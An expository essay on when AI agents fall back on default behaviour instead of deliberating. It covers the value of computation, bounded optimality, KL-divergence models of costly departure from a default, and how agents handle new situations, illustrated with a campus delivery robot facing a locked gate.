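# Default behaviour, costly deliberation and new situations in AI agents

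## What a default is, what thinking costs and what makes a situation new

An AI agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Its default is the response it gives without further thinking. It can also deliberate, which means computing before it acts to try to find a better action. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists have studied the trade-off between the two since the 1950s, because deliberation often improves a choice but always uses resources such as time.

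A delivery robot that carries parcels across a university campus might learn, over some months, a route through a garden. On most days no route is quicker. One morning the garden gate is locked. The robot can keep backing away and pushing at the gate, as it learned to do when the gate sticks, or it can stop for twenty seconds and work out a way round by the road. Those twenty seconds would have been wasted on all the mornings when the gate was open.

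The robot learned its default from experience. A language model gets its defaults from training, and a programmer can also write a default directly into a system. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) gives the example of a Kubernetes operator, a program that keeps a group of servers in a desired state. When the servers drift from that state, the program applies corrective steps that a developer wrote in advance. It doesn't work out a new course of action, and it doesn't need to for the kinds of drift the developer foresaw.

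### Two ways of choosing an action

A reactive policy is a learned rule that maps what the agent observes directly to an action. A planner uses a model of the world to search through possible sequences of actions before choosing one. In *When to Plan*, Labiosa and Hanna (2026) built simulated agents with both, and a trained controller that picks between them. In one task, the agent must collect a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal. The reactive policy is a small group of neural networks that learned by copying the planner's moves on half of the layouts. It produces a move almost at once, usually a good one on layouts like those it trained on but often a poor one on others.

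Labiosa and Hanna's planner uses A* search, a standard method. It keeps a collection of partial routes and repeatedly extends the most promising one, judged by the steps taken so far plus an estimate of the steps remaining, until it reaches the goal or a depth limit. The planner can handle unfamiliar layouts because the researchers give it a correct model of the world, which few real robots have.

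They measure both thinking and acting in time. Each move takes one unit, and planning *k* steps ahead adds α*k* units, with α set at 0.5 in the main experiments. Planning ten steps and then carrying them out therefore uses 15 units, while ten reactive moves use 10. The plan saves time only if the reactive policy would have needed more than 15 moves to get equally far. The agent carries out each plan to the end without checking it again, so even a new plan becomes a routine until it ends.

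Planners of this sort need someone to specify beforehand the possible actions and what each one does. Agents built on language models often work with tools and websites that nobody has described to them in that way. Foster points out that such an agent has to judge, while acting, what a tool will do and whether it can undo a step. It therefore has to deliberate about its environment as well as about which action to take.

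A language model deliberates by writing text. It produces its output in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and each step becomes part of the input for the next. Reasoning effort is a setting, or the model's own choice, that determines how much it reasons before it answers or acts. OpenAI's developer guide lists levels from "none" to "max", depending on the model. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, Claude models almost always reason first at the default "high" level, but skip the reasoning on simple tasks at "low". Simple tasks therefore have to be identified before the reasoning begins, and a task can be misjudged because it looks simpler than it is.

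### What thinking costs

The price of a language model's reasoning is easy to calculate. According to a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*, customers pay the same rate for reasoning as for the answer, so a 300-token answer with 3,000 tokens of reasoning is billed as about 3,300 tokens. OpenAI's product page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists a price of $50 per million output tokens. At that rate the request costs 16.5 cents, excluding input, and the answer alone would have cost 1.5 cents. A single user might not care, but a company that sends a million such requests a day would pay an extra $150,000 daily for the reasoning. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 with an adjustable effort setting, Fortune's *Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5* (2026) linked the feature to business customers' growing worry about their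 AI bills.

Computing drains the robot's battery and delays the parcel. While the robot is still comparing roads, it may also miss a gardener walking past with a key. Foster's list of what an agent spends on deciding includes information, risk and human attention as well as computation and money. A robot that phones its supervisor at every sticking gate saves processor time but takes up the supervisor's attention.

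The cost of thinking can exceed any possible benefit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* quotes a 1967 example from the statistician Leonard Savage, in which a person has to bet on a remote digit of pi. Under classical decision theory, people should act on everything that follows logically from what they know. The digit does follow, so the person should compute it, even if the computing costs more than the prize. Savage thought this plainly wasteful. He also suspected, but could not prove, that a theory that accounted for the cost of thinking would lead to paradox. Later theorists accounted for it anyway, by defining the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the chosen action minus the cost of the computing.

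In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon proposed replacing the perfectly informed maximiser of economic theory with a chooser who has limited information and limited power to compute. He later used the term bounded rationality for choosing well with the time, information and computation one has. Such a chooser accepts the first option that is good enough, a strategy known as satisficing. Someone selling a house might set $15,000 as an acceptable price and wait for an offer above it. The formula for the price that would maximise expected proceeds requires nearly complete knowledge of the offers still to come. Satisficing also shortens the search in chess. Simon estimated that eight moves by each side from a middle-game position allow about 10²⁴ legal continuations. By searching only for clearly won positions, and dropping a move once he found a strong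 reply, he cut the lines he had to examine to fewer than 100 in each of the two positions he tried.

In Simon's account, an agent can save effort and still notice when its usual method has stopped working, though people sometimes cite him as if satisficing meant sticking to a rule of thumb. In his example, a seller who gets no acceptable offer lowers the price. Similarly, a chooser who finds nothing satisfactory among the familiar options may start looking for others. Simon also doubted that a chooser generally knows what resources further search would take, which is awkward for any theory that has the agent weigh them exactly.

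### New to a strategy

The locked gate is new in the sense used by Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), who study agents that operate a computer by typing commands. *When Successful Strategies Fail* defines novelty as a change that breaks an assumption on which an otherwise successful strategy depends, while the task and the standard of success stay the same. In one of the paper's examples, an agent saves its results in a certain folder and assumes it can write there. If someone makes the folder read-only, the old commands fail, but the agent can still finish the job by restoring write access. Singh and colleagues kept a change in their tests only if the original solution failed after it and an adapted solution succeeded.

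One change can therefore ruin one plan and leave another untouched. A second robot that always takes the road is unaffected when the garden gate is locked. Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, showed this with a standard exercise in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. Their agent simulates the result of each push, using fixed values for gravity, the length of the pole and so on, and chooses the better one. When they changed gravity or the length of the pole within reasonable limits, the agent balanced the pole just as well as before, even though its simulations now used the wrong numbers. Wrong gravity seldom changed which push was better. A steady sideways force often did, so performance dropped when they added one, and it dropped further the stronger the force was.

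Boult and colleagues use "novelty" more broadly than Singh and colleagues do. They count the changed gravity as a novelty, and call it "managed" because it does little harm. *NovPhy* (2023), a testbed for physical reasoning, cites a similarly broad definition from a research programme at the US defence agency DARPA, which covers situations that violate assumptions in the agent's model of the world. The broad sense suits a researcher who wants to know whether that model is correct. The narrower sense is more useful for judging when a default stops being safe, because an agent with the wrong value for gravity but a perfectly balanced pole has no reason to change what it does.

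A situation can become more difficult without becoming new. Thirty parcels instead of ten make the robot's round longer and harder to schedule, but every assumption behind its route still holds. Chess is also extremely difficult, yet its rules stay the same. A task can even become so difficult that no strategy works. For example, once the sideways force on the cart exceeds the agent's own push, the pole falls whatever the agent does.

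Random noise doesn't make a situation new. The robot's wheels slip a little on wet paving, by a different amount each time, and a sound route allows for that. Boult and colleagues likewise treat a pole that starts at a slightly different angle as belonging to the same world. *Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents* (2021) separates novelty from surprise, which occurs when an event happens that the agent's prior knowledge made very improbable in that setting. A novelty can be surprising, but so can something the agent has met before. If the university locks the garden every graduation day and the robot has learned a detour for it, a locked gate is improbable on any given morning but not new to the robot's strategy, which already includes the detour.

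Unfamiliar appearance is the easiest of these to mistake for novelty. If the gate is painted red, it looks unlike anything the robot has seen, but it still opens the same way. Boult and colleagues describe a transmission fault that garbles the image of a scene the agent has viewed before, so the input looks new although the world has not changed. A new situation that looks familiar is more dangerous. For example, a locked gate can look exactly like an unlocked one from ten metres away.

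### Two claims that need separate evidence

Suppose the robot spends its morning pushing at the gate. We could claim that it followed a routine where it should not have, and also that it did so because thinking is costly. The first claim can be true even if the second is false, but people often present evidence for the first as if it established both.

The same behaviour could have other causes. The robot may lack knowledge. If its map doesn't show the road, it can't find the detour by planning on that map for longer. It may have trained only on gates that stick and then give way, so that pushing harder looks correct however long it computes. Or it may have misread an instruction, taking "use the garden route" as an order when the dispatcher meant it as a suggestion. Something similar could explain why some language models advise a person to walk to a nearby car wash, even though the car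 has to be there to be washed.

The balancing agent of Boult and colleagues fails under the sideways force even though it deliberates before every push and so saves no effort. It fails because its simulation contains the wrong value for that force and it has no way to correct the error.

To show that cost makes agents rely on defaults, an experimenter has to vary the cost and hold everything else fixed. Labiosa and Hanna did this in simulation. As they raised the cost of planning, the trained agents used the reactive policy more often, so here saving effort does cause the reliance on defaults. But in some of these cases the reactive policy chose worse moves and still got the better total score once planning time was counted. Whether an agent should have followed its default therefore depends on whether the score includes the cost of planning.

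The evidence for language models is less clear. Singh and colleagues told their agents exactly what had changed, but not how to respond, and the agents recovered on average 71.7% of the success they had lost to the change. This suggests that the agents lacked knowledge, but telling them about the change also spared them the work of finding it. Failing to notice the change was also only part of the problem. Two models, GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20, recognised it in about 80% of their runs, but GPT-5.5 went on to revise its strategy in 77.5% of runs and Grok-4.20 in only 47.1%.

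More reasoning did not help every model. Moving from low to high effort cut the loss for GPT-5.4-mini from 44.0 to 32.6 percentage points, as expected if too little thinking was part of the problem, but raised it for Kimi-2.6 from 17.4 to 21.0. Changing the effort setting is also a crude test of whether agents follow routines to save effort, because it acts only after training. If training rewarded short answers, the model may already have learned to prefer the usual procedure, and extra reasoning when it acts may not remove that preference. A routine that persists at high effort is therefore evidence against the idea that the agent is saving effort now, but it leaves open whether pressure to think less during training helped form the routine.

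## Deciding whether more thinking is worth its cost

The statistician I. J. Good included the cost of thinking in the theory of rational choice, which Savage feared would lead to paradox. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) quotes Good's definition of Type II rationality as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". Expected utility is the average value of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A Type I agent picks the action with the highest expected utility regardless of how long that action takes to find, whereas a Type II agent counts that time as a cost.

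If thinking were free, an agent would not need to decide whether to do more of it. Some decision theorists name after Good the principle that one should never turn down free information, since at worst one can ignore it. Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* describes the usual view that apparent exceptions to this principle hide a cost of learning. The agent has to weigh that cost against the benefit of a better choice. Metareasoning is deciding whether to think, for how long and about what.

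In 1968 Good proposed controlling a chess program's search in this way. Matheson reached the same idea independently that year, starting from a theory of how much information is worth to a decision maker (Hay, Russell and colleagues, *Selecting Computations*, 2014). Russell and Wefald implemented the idea in a working game program in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989).

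### The value of a computation

Russell and Wefald treated each step of thinking as an action with a cost and an expected benefit. In words, the formula is:

value of computation = expected value of the best action after thinking − expected value of the best action now − cost of thinking

The agent carries out the computation with the highest value. When no computation has a value above zero, it stops and acts.

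Suppose the default is worth 10, and an alternative is equally likely to be worth 16 or 0. Some thinking would reveal which. Without it, the default is the better choice, because the alternative is worth 8 on average. An agent that thinks will switch if the alternative is worth 16 and keep the default if it is worth 0, so it gets 0.5 × 16 + 0.5 × 10 = 13 on average. Thinking raises the expected payoff from 10 to 13, so it is worth any cost below 3. The value of the computation is 2 if the cost is 1, but −1 if the cost is 4, in which case the agent should take the default without thinking further.

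Thinking helps only when it changes the agent's choice. If the alternative were worth either 9 or 0, the agent would keep the default whatever it found out, so removing all the uncertainty by thinking would gain it nothing.

An option can also deserve thought when it looks worse than the default, as the alternative does here. Hay and colleagues criticised a popular method of searching for moves in the board game Go on these grounds. The method borrows its rules from bandit problems, in which a gambler learns about slot machines by playing them and loses money on the bad ones. Simulating a bad move in Go uses only computing time, so the borrowed rules steer the search too strongly away from moves that currently look poor. They also don't specify when to stop searching and play.

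The result depends on the agent's own probabilities. If the agent estimates only a 1 in 20 chance that the alternative has a payoff of 16, thinking raises the expected payoff to just 10.3, so it is not worthwhile if its cost exceeds 0.3. The formula gives the same answer even if that estimate is out of date.

The formula in Icard's *Resource Rationality* (2023) compares the result of thinking with the agent's default behaviour instead of its best action now. In the example the two are the same, but they differ when the default is a poor habit and the agent already has enough information to do better. To identify its best action now, an agent has to compare its options, which itself takes some thought.

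### Why agents have to estimate it

In the example, a single computation settled everything, but real agents can usually run many, and each result affects which one to run next. *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2018) describes an emergency manager who must decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado arrives. She has little time to run simulations, each of which gives a rough estimate of the damage to one city. To work out the exact value of the first simulation, she would have to consider every result it might give, the simulation she would run next in each case, the possible results of that one, and so on until she stopped.

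In one of Callaway and colleagues' tests, an agent chooses among several actions, each with an unknown chance of success, and can first run up to 24 simulations. It tallies the simulated successes and failures for each action. With two actions there are 20,475 possible sets of tallies, and with five there are about 131 million. An exact solution must specify, for every set, whether to run another simulation and which action to simulate.

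Russell and Subramanian warn that deciding what to think about is often harder for an agent than solving the original problem. *Metareasoning in uncertain environments* (2024) extends exact methods to larger problems, but reports that most recent studies still rely on approximations or keep the problem small.

Hay and colleagues proved a bound that doesn't require an exact solution. An agent that chooses its computations optimally will, on average, perform no more of them than the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. Perfect information is worth 3 in the example above, so if each step of thinking cost 0.5, an optimal agent would take at most six steps on average.

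A single run can go on much longer. In one of their cases, the agent knows that one action succeeds half the time, and that another succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time. It simulates the second action to find out which. Whenever the simulated successes and failures are equal in number, the agent has the same reason to continue as it had at the start. It can therefore do more simulation than the decision was worth without making a mistake at any step.

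### Treating each computation as the last

Russell and Wefald's program avoided the full calculation by valuing each computation as if the agent had to act immediately afterwards. Callaway and colleagues point out that this myopic, or one-step, approximation gives the best possible result when each computation improves the decision by less than the one before (diminishing returns).

The one-step formula fails when a single computation can't change the decision but several together could. Suppose the payoffs are the same as before, but the agent can't find out for certain what the alternative yields and can only run simulations that are right 60% of the time. One favourable result raises the chance that the alternative yields 16 from 50% to 60%, which makes its expected payoff 9.6. The default still yields 10, so the agent would keep it whether the result was favourable or unfavourable. According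 to the formula, the first simulation therefore has no benefit, and the agent never runs it, however few resources it uses.

Now suppose each simulation subtracts 0.01 from the agent's total. An agent could keep simulating until either the favourable results led by six, when it would switch, or the unfavourable ones led by four, when it would keep the default. On average, it would need about 19 simulations and finish with about 11.9 after the deductions, compared with 10 for the myopic agent.

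Hay and colleagues proved that the optimal policy always computes when the myopic rule recommends it, and sometimes continues when the myopic rule stops. An agent that uses the myopic rule can therefore stay with its default even when the benefit of more thinking would easily have outweighed the time and computation required. In such a case, those demands alone don't justify the agent's behaviour, because it also underestimates the benefit of thinking.

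The shortcut can still be useful, even though Russell and Wefald showed that its assumption doesn't hold in general. Their program for the board game Othello soundly beat a program that used alpha-beta search, a standard method, while examining significantly fewer positions. Both programs evaluated positions in the same way.

Callaway and colleagues measured how much the myopic shortcut loses in a test with two to five actions. A successful action earned a reward of 1, and they averaged scores over computation costs from 0.0001 to 0.1 per simulation. The optimal policy scored 0.66, the myopic policy 0.60, and an agent that always ran as many simulations as it could 0.20. Over this range, thinking slightly too little was far less harmful than always running the maximum. The highest costs explain much of the 0.20 score, because 24 simulations at 0.1 each cost 2.4, more than twice the reward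 for success.

Their own method scored 0.65. It relies on the benefit of a computation usually lying between the one-step estimate and the value of perfect information, leaving aside the resources the computation uses. The program combines such estimates and learns from practice how much weight to give each. Researchers have since used the value of computation in training language models. A learned estimate takes little computation to use, but it reflects the problems the agent practised on.

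### The cost of deciding whether to think

Estimating whether thinking is worthwhile has its own cost, even if a small one. In the earlier example, thinking reveals the alternative's payoff. If thinking costs 2.5, an agent that thinks first gets 13 − 2.5 = 10.5, compared with 10 for acting at once. But if working this out costs another 1, the agent is left with 9.5, which is less than it would have got by acting at once. Perhaps it should have checked first whether the calculation was worth doing, but that check would also have had a cost.

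*Ties* (Weatherson 2024) traces the worry about costly deliberation through a century of economics. Frank Knight remarked in a 1921 footnote that it is rational to be irrational when deliberation costs more than it is worth. John Conlisk described the resulting regress in 1996. If P is the original problem, F(P) is the same problem with the cost of solving P included. Solving F(P) also has a cost, which gives F(F(P)), and so on without end. Conlisk suggested that the later problems are so convoluted that one can safely ignore them. Weatherson finds this unsatisfying, because a convoluted problem can still have serious consequences and Conlisk's reply gives no good reason to stop at one level instead of another.

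Weatherson argues that a rational agent has to act as the solution to F(P) recommends, but doesn't have to work that solution out. In his example, a shopper called David takes the nearest can of chickpeas unless it is badly dented or leaking, but always opens a carton of eggs before buying it. Bad chickpeas are rare, and he couldn't detect most of them by looking. Cracked eggs are more common, and lifting a lid is easy. Spending a Saturday afternoon calculating how carefully to check each kind of food would waste David's time. Weatherson considers him rational if he does what he would have decided that afternoon, without doing the calculation.

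Icard similarly replies that the formula is a standard for judging the agent from outside, which the agent itself need not consult. When thinking takes more effort than its benefits justify, the agent does well not to think at all, even about whether to think.

I find the reply convincing as a defence of the standard, but it doesn't explain how David came by such good habits.

 Experience, training or a designer has to supply them.

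### Judging the whole program

Russell and Subramanian give that job to the designer. They stop asking which computations are best for a given decision, and ask which program is best for a given machine. Their standard is bounded optimality. It starts with a machine M, the set of all programs that M can run, and a set of environments **E**, in which each environment E has a probability p(E). Let V(l, M, E) be how well things turn out when program l runs on M in environment E, with the effects of any delay included. The value of the program is the average over the environments:

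V(l, M, **E**) = Σ p(E) · V(l, M, E)

A bounded-optimal agent runs the program that maximises this sum. The program may do a lot of metareasoning or none at all, because only its results count.

Russell and Subramanian illustrate the idea with chess on a personal computer with 8 megabytes of memory, under tournament rules and against human grandmasters. No program can find the perfect move every time. A program that searched every line to the end would choose correctly but lose on time. However, only a finite number of programs fit into 8 megabytes, so at least one of them must have the best expected score, which makes this an achievable standard, unlike perfect play.

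Finding that program is hard. The number of candidates has more than 20 million digits, and Russell and Subramanian don't claim to know which is best. Icard cites work suggesting that finding the best strategy under limited resources is often as hard as the original task, and that evolution faces the same obstacle. Bounded optimality therefore moves the work of deciding how to think from the agent to its designer, which saves work overall if the designer does this once and the agent then makes a million decisions.

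Russell and Subramanian could find the best program for simple machines. One example is a mail sorter that reads handwritten postcodes with neural networks, the slower of which are more accurate. If every second of delay reduces the sorter's score by the same amount, the best program runs only the network with the highest accuracy after subtracting the penalty for its running time. If the next letter may arrive at any moment, it can be better to run several networks, from fastest to slowest. The fast network's answer serves as a default, which the machine acts on if the next letter comes early. If there is time, a slower network replaces it with a better answer.

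In Russell and Subramanian's simulation, with a letter arriving every ten seconds on average, the best sequence did about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware. It also handled increasingly irregular arrival times better. They concluded that an agent with limited resources should probably have several defaults of increasing sophistication.

### Best for which environments?

The sum in the definition covers only the environments the designer included, weighted by the probabilities the designer assigned, so which program is better depends on those choices. Suppose thinking reduces the reward by 2, and compare a program that always thinks with one that always takes the default of 10. If the alternative yields 16 half the time, the thinking program averages 11 and does better. If the alternative yields 16 only 1 time in 20, the thinking program's average falls to 8.3, which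 is worse than the default.

An environment outside the set adds nothing to the sum, however badly the program would do there. Suppose the default scores 10 in every environment the designer has considered. A program that loses 0.2 by checking that the default still works scores 9.8, and one that doesn't check scores 10, so the program without the check is the better of the two under the definition. If the world then changes so that the default loses 100, that program loses 100 each time, even though it was optimal for the environments it was built for.

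The result changes if the designer allows for the bad environment. Suppose it has a probability of 1 in 100, and a program that detects it can stop and get 0. The program without the check then averages 8.9, and the one with it averages 9.7. So bounded optimality doesn't by itself make agents fragile. A bounded-optimal program will include a safeguard that prevents more expected loss than it causes, but only if the designer has thought of that kind of loss.

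Russell and Subramanian found a way to protect a program against not knowing how much time it has, but not against other kinds of ignorance. Their "universal" program runs a series of programs, each built for a deadline twice as long as the previous one. In the mail-sorting simulation, a universal program on a machine four times as fast had higher throughput and accuracy than programs designed for the particular rate at which letters arrived, at every rate they tried. Their proof assumes that the ranking of actions stays the same throughout. A locked gate breaks that assumption because it makes the usual route worse than the detour.

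Their results on learning are similarly limited because they assume that future cases come from the same distribution as past ones. Russell and Subramanian call this requirement too restrictive. They expect that an agent whose program is too small to cover everything it meets will have to rewrite that program as it becomes obsolete.

### Running out of time

Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, object to defining a limited agent as one that uses metareasoning. An ordinary rational agent chooses the policy π with the highest utility U(π). A metareasoning agent chooses the one with the highest U(π) − C(π), where C(π) is the cost of evaluating the policy. But if we define U′(π) = U(π) − C(π), the metareasoning agent is again maximizing a function, as if it had no limits. The new problem is typically harder than the old one, and U′ leaves out the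 cost of solving it.

They don't deny that agents can use metareasoning, for example to divide up their time in advance, but they argue that an agent can never fully account for its own limits this way. The objection is weaker against bounded optimality, because the agent doesn't have to solve the larger problem, though its designer still does.

Their alternative is an agent that tries to maximise U until something interrupts it. It doesn't know when the interruption will come, so it keeps a usable answer ready and improves it for as long as it can. Someone looking for the longest straw in a huge pile might work like this, holding on to the longest one so far until a bell rings. They would have kept looking without the bell and never weighed length against time, even though they seem to an observer to have traded one for the other.

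The same behaviour can therefore fit the formula U − C whether the agent weighed the cost of thinking, its designer did so beforehand, or the agent ran out of time. This matters for the claim that agents follow routines because thinking is costly. An agent that weighs the cost might think for longer if it learned that more was at stake, but one that has run out of time can't. If time runs out before it starts thinking, it acts on its default.

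## Treating the default as a starting point that is costly to leave

A theory that subtracts the cost of thinking from utility has to specify what that cost depends on. Ortega and colleagues make it depend on how far the agent moves from its default. Their agent begins with a default policy p0, which gives the probability of each action before the agent puts any effort into the case at hand. Thinking turns p0 into a new policy p. The agent chooses the p that maximises

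F(p) = Σ p(a)·U(a) − (1/β) · Σ p(a)·log[p(a)/p0(a)]

where U(a) is the utility of action a, and both sums run over all the actions.

The first sum is the expected utility. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much p differs from p0. It is the average, weighted by the new probabilities, of the logarithm of each action's new probability divided by its default probability. The divergence is zero if the agent keeps its default, and it grows as the agent more often takes actions that used to be rare. With natural logarithms, always taking the same action gives a divergence of about 0.7 if that action's default probability was 1 in 2, and about 4.6 if it was 1 in 100.

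Each unit of divergence from the default reduces the agent's utility by 1/β. An agent with a high β can therefore change course with little loss of utility, while one with a low β loses a lot from even a small change.

To find the best policy, add the condition that the probabilities sum to 1, using a constant μ (a Lagrange multiplier), and set the derivative with respect to each p(a) to zero:

U(a) − (1/β)·(log[p(a)/p0(a)] + 1) − μ = 0

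Since μ is the same for every action, log[p(a)/p0(a)] must equal βU(a) plus a constant. Taking exponentials gives

p(a) = p0(a)·exp(βU(a)) / Z

where Z is the sum of p0(a)·exp(βU(a)) over all the actions, so that the probabilities add up to 1. F is concave, so this is its maximum. As β approaches zero, p becomes the default. As β grows without limit, the agent settles on the best action that its default allows.

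### A better action that the agent seldom takes

Suppose the delivery robot's default gives the garden route a probability of 0.99 and the road 0.01. Then someone locks the gate, which makes the road 3 units better than the garden route. The odds of taking the road were 1 to 99, and the formula multiplies them by exp(3β). With β = 1 that is a factor of about 20, so the robot takes the road about 17% of the time. With β = 2 it takes the road about 80% of the time. If the default had given the two routes equal probability, the robot would take the road about 95% of the time with β = 1.

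The formula contains the correct utilities, so the robot has no false belief about the routes. It would always take the road if changing its policy carried no penalty. In this model, that penalty alone is enough to keep an agent on a routine that no longer fits.

By its own measure, though, the robot is making no mistake. If the locked garden counts as 0, always taking the road would gain 3 units but incur a penalty of 4.6 for changing the policy, for a total of −1.6. Keeping the default scores 0.03, and the 17% policy scores 0.17, the best available. The penalty doesn't affect someone waiting for a parcel, so from that person's point of view the robot loses about 2.5 units on an average morning.

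A default this lopsided can be the right one. In *Bounded Rational Decision-Making from Elementary Computations That Reduce Uncertainty*, Gottwald and Braun (2019) considered an agent that uses a single default in many situations. The best such default is the average of the policies the agent ends up using, weighted by how often each situation occurs. In their simulation with 20 situations, the best default for an agent with a low β covered only the actions suited to the most common situations.

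A default that leaves out rare actions can be dangerous. Suppose the garden is the right route on 99 mornings in 100 and the road on the other one, and the right route is always 3 units better. With β = 2, the best default gives the road a probability of about 0.008. With β = 1, it gives the road a probability of zero. Because the formula multiplies the default probability, an action that starts at zero stays at zero, however good it becomes. Unless something revised its default, the robot would never take the road, even if the university closed the garden permanently.

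### Does divergence measure computation?

The main objection to the model is that divergence from a default may not measure the computation that a real machine uses. If a robot spends twenty seconds comparing routes and then chooses its default route through the garden, the divergence is zero. It can also diverge with almost no computation, by following a stored rule to take the road when the gate is locked. In *Non-Equilibrium Relations for Bounded Rational Decision-Making in Changing Environments*, Grau-Moya, Krüger and Braun (2017) state that they assume divergence is an appropriate measure.

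Gottwald and Braun point out that the work needed to narrow down a set of options depends on the procedure. Searching 1,024 names one by one for the right one can take about a thousand checks. If the list is sorted, about ten are enough, because each check halves the remaining names. The divergence is a logarithm, so it reflects the work of halving much better than the work of searching name by name.

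Ortega and colleagues justify the logarithm by treating deliberation as a search in which the agent draws options at random until it hits a target. They require the cost to depend only on the chance of a hit, to rise as this chance falls, and to add up across successive stages, so that narrowing a hundred options to ten and then ten to one costs the same as narrowing a hundred to one directly. Only a logarithm meets these conditions, so the cost is proportional to the logarithm of the expected number of draws.

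They also give a search procedure that produces the model's choices. The agent draws an action from its default and accepts it with probability exp(β(U(a) − U*)), where U* is the highest utility available. If it rejects the action, it draws again. The agent doesn't have to compute Z by summing over every possible action, which would be unmanageable in a large problem. It also doesn't have to work out how much effort its own thinking takes, so it avoids the regress of thinking about whether to think.

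With β = 1, the robot accepts the road whenever it draws it, but accepts the locked garden only 5% of the time. Starting from the 0.99 default, it needs about 17 draws on average before it accepts an option, and about 80 with β = 2. With an even default and β = 1, it needs only about two. So an agent that searches this way does need more draws to move away from a strong default.

However, divergence matches work only loosely. Grau-Moya and colleagues note that the expected number of draws is at least the exponential of the divergence. For the robot with β = 1, that minimum is 1.4 draws, far below the actual 17. If each draw takes the same time, the search time also grows with the number of draws, not with its logarithm. And a robot that searches this way learns that the road is better only when it happens to draw the road. Its routine then persists partly because it hasn't yet considered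 the alternative, which weakens the claim that the robot knows better and is held back only by the work of deliberation.

The best reply comes from Gottwald and Braun, who suggest treating the divergence as a minimum. Under many other measures of effort, an agent can potentially reduce the total by splitting a decision into stages, such as choosing a district before choosing a street. The divergence gives the same total however the agent splits the decision, so it may describe the part of the effort that no cleverer procedure can remove. The stored rule is consistent with this minimum if we count it as part of the robot's default for locked gates, since the work of forming the rule is already done. The twenty seconds of checking are also consistent with it, because a robot can always use more effort than the minimum.

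They also proved that as β rises, the optimal policy moves away from the default by every measure of cost in a broad class, not just by the divergence. The general direction of the model's prediction is therefore fairly secure, but the 17% is much less so, because another measure of cost would give a different number.

### A policy one step behind

An agent can also follow an outdated policy because it finds out about a change too late. Grau-Moya and Braun (2013), in *Bounded Rational Decision-Making in Changing Environments*, studied an agent that acts on its old policy p0, then notices that the utilities have changed, and instantly computes the best new policy p1 for its β. They compared what the agent gained from the change with what it could have gained by using p1 in time, after paying for the move to p1. The difference is the lost utility:

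(1/β) · Σ p0(a)·log[p0(a)/p1(a)]

This loss is the same divergence with the old and new policies swapped. It is large when the old policy often picks actions that the new one would almost never pick.

In their simulation, an agent's default gives two actions equal probability. Over four equal steps, the utility of one action falls by a total of 2 and that of the other rises by a total of 5. The agent updates its policy after each step. An agent with β = 5 loses almost nothing after the first step, because by then it has switched to the better action. Its total loss by the formula is about 0.74, compared with about 3.4 if the whole change came at once. Spreading the change over more steps lowers the loss, which falls to zero if the change is infinitely slow.

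A high β helped here because the same action stayed better throughout. Grau-Moya and Braun warn that in other environments an agent with plenty of resources could still lose a lot. For example, if the better action alternated at every step, an agent that adapted fully each time would always choose the action that had just stopped being best.

The measure compares an agent only with what it could have done at its own β. An agent with β near zero has almost no measured loss because it could hardly have changed its policy. So an agent can have a small loss and still perform very poorly.

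The agent lags because it notices the change late. Once it has noticed, it computes its new policy instantly, so the lag would remain even if deliberation took no effort. An observer who saw only the agent's choices could easily mistake this for the robot's tendency to keep its old policy because a new one takes effort to compute.

In the later paper, Grau-Moya and colleagues also let agents deliberate after a change but before acting. Such an agent loses utility only if it has to stop deliberating before it reaches the best policy. In another simulation, an agent adjusted its actions by small random steps, keeping every step that brought it closer to a target and some that took it further away. When the target jumped, the agent took a few dozen trials to catch up. It lost less when the target covered the same distance in 23 small moves.

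### Learning a simple default

In minimum description length control (MDL-C), the agent learns its default from its own solutions to earlier tasks. *Minimum Description Length Control* (Moskovitz, Kao and colleagues, 2022) presents the method as a way to help agents learn new tasks faster. *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* (Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues, 2024) uses it to simulate findings about habit and mental effort.

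Under the minimum description length principle, the best model of some data is the one that gives the shortest total description, which is the length of the model plus the length of the corrections needed where the data differ from it. In MDL-C, the data are the agent's successful behaviour and the model is its default policy.

The agent in the 2024 simulations has two neural networks of the same design, which receive the same inputs. One produces the default policy π0. The other produces the control policy π, which determines what the agent actually does. Training maximises

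expected reward − λ·[L(π0) + L(π|π0)]

where L(π|π0) is the divergence of the control policy from the default, L(π0) is the complexity of the default, and λ sets how heavily both count. To keep the default simple, the researchers add random noise to its network and train it to tolerate as much noise as possible. Connections that do little to predict the control policy then fade away.

The control policy learns to collect reward in each task, while the default learns the parts of that behaviour that recur often and are simple to describe. In one simulation, a cue indicated which of two places the agent should go to, and it indicated one more often. The complete agent could reach either place. With the control network removed, it ignored the cue and always went to the more frequent place.

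They also simulated the Stroop task, in which people have to name the ink colour of a printed colour word. People are slow when the word and the ink conflict, because reading the word is the more practised response. The default network learned to read the word whatever the instruction was. When the agent had to name a conflicting ink colour, its control policy diverged most from the default and it took longest to respond. When it could choose between sets of trials, it preferred the set with fewer conflicts, as people do. Each conflict adds to the divergence penalty, so the agent scores better by avoiding tasks that require overriding its default.

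The simulations reproduced several other findings. The agent tended to repeat its earlier choices whether or not they had led to reward. After long training on one action, it was slow to give that action up once the reward no longer depended on it. The action had become part of the default by then, so the penalty for divergence discouraged the agent from stopping. Removing the default network weakened this effect. The agent also relied on a single feature when comparing options that had several, but weighed the features more evenly when the penalty was smaller.

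These results match the general pattern of the experiments on people and animals, but the researchers did not try to fit the exact effect sizes. One result also needed carefully chosen settings. With those settings, the control policy took account of how the task worked, while the default mostly repeated whatever had just earned a reward. Most other settings produced mixtures of these two behaviours.

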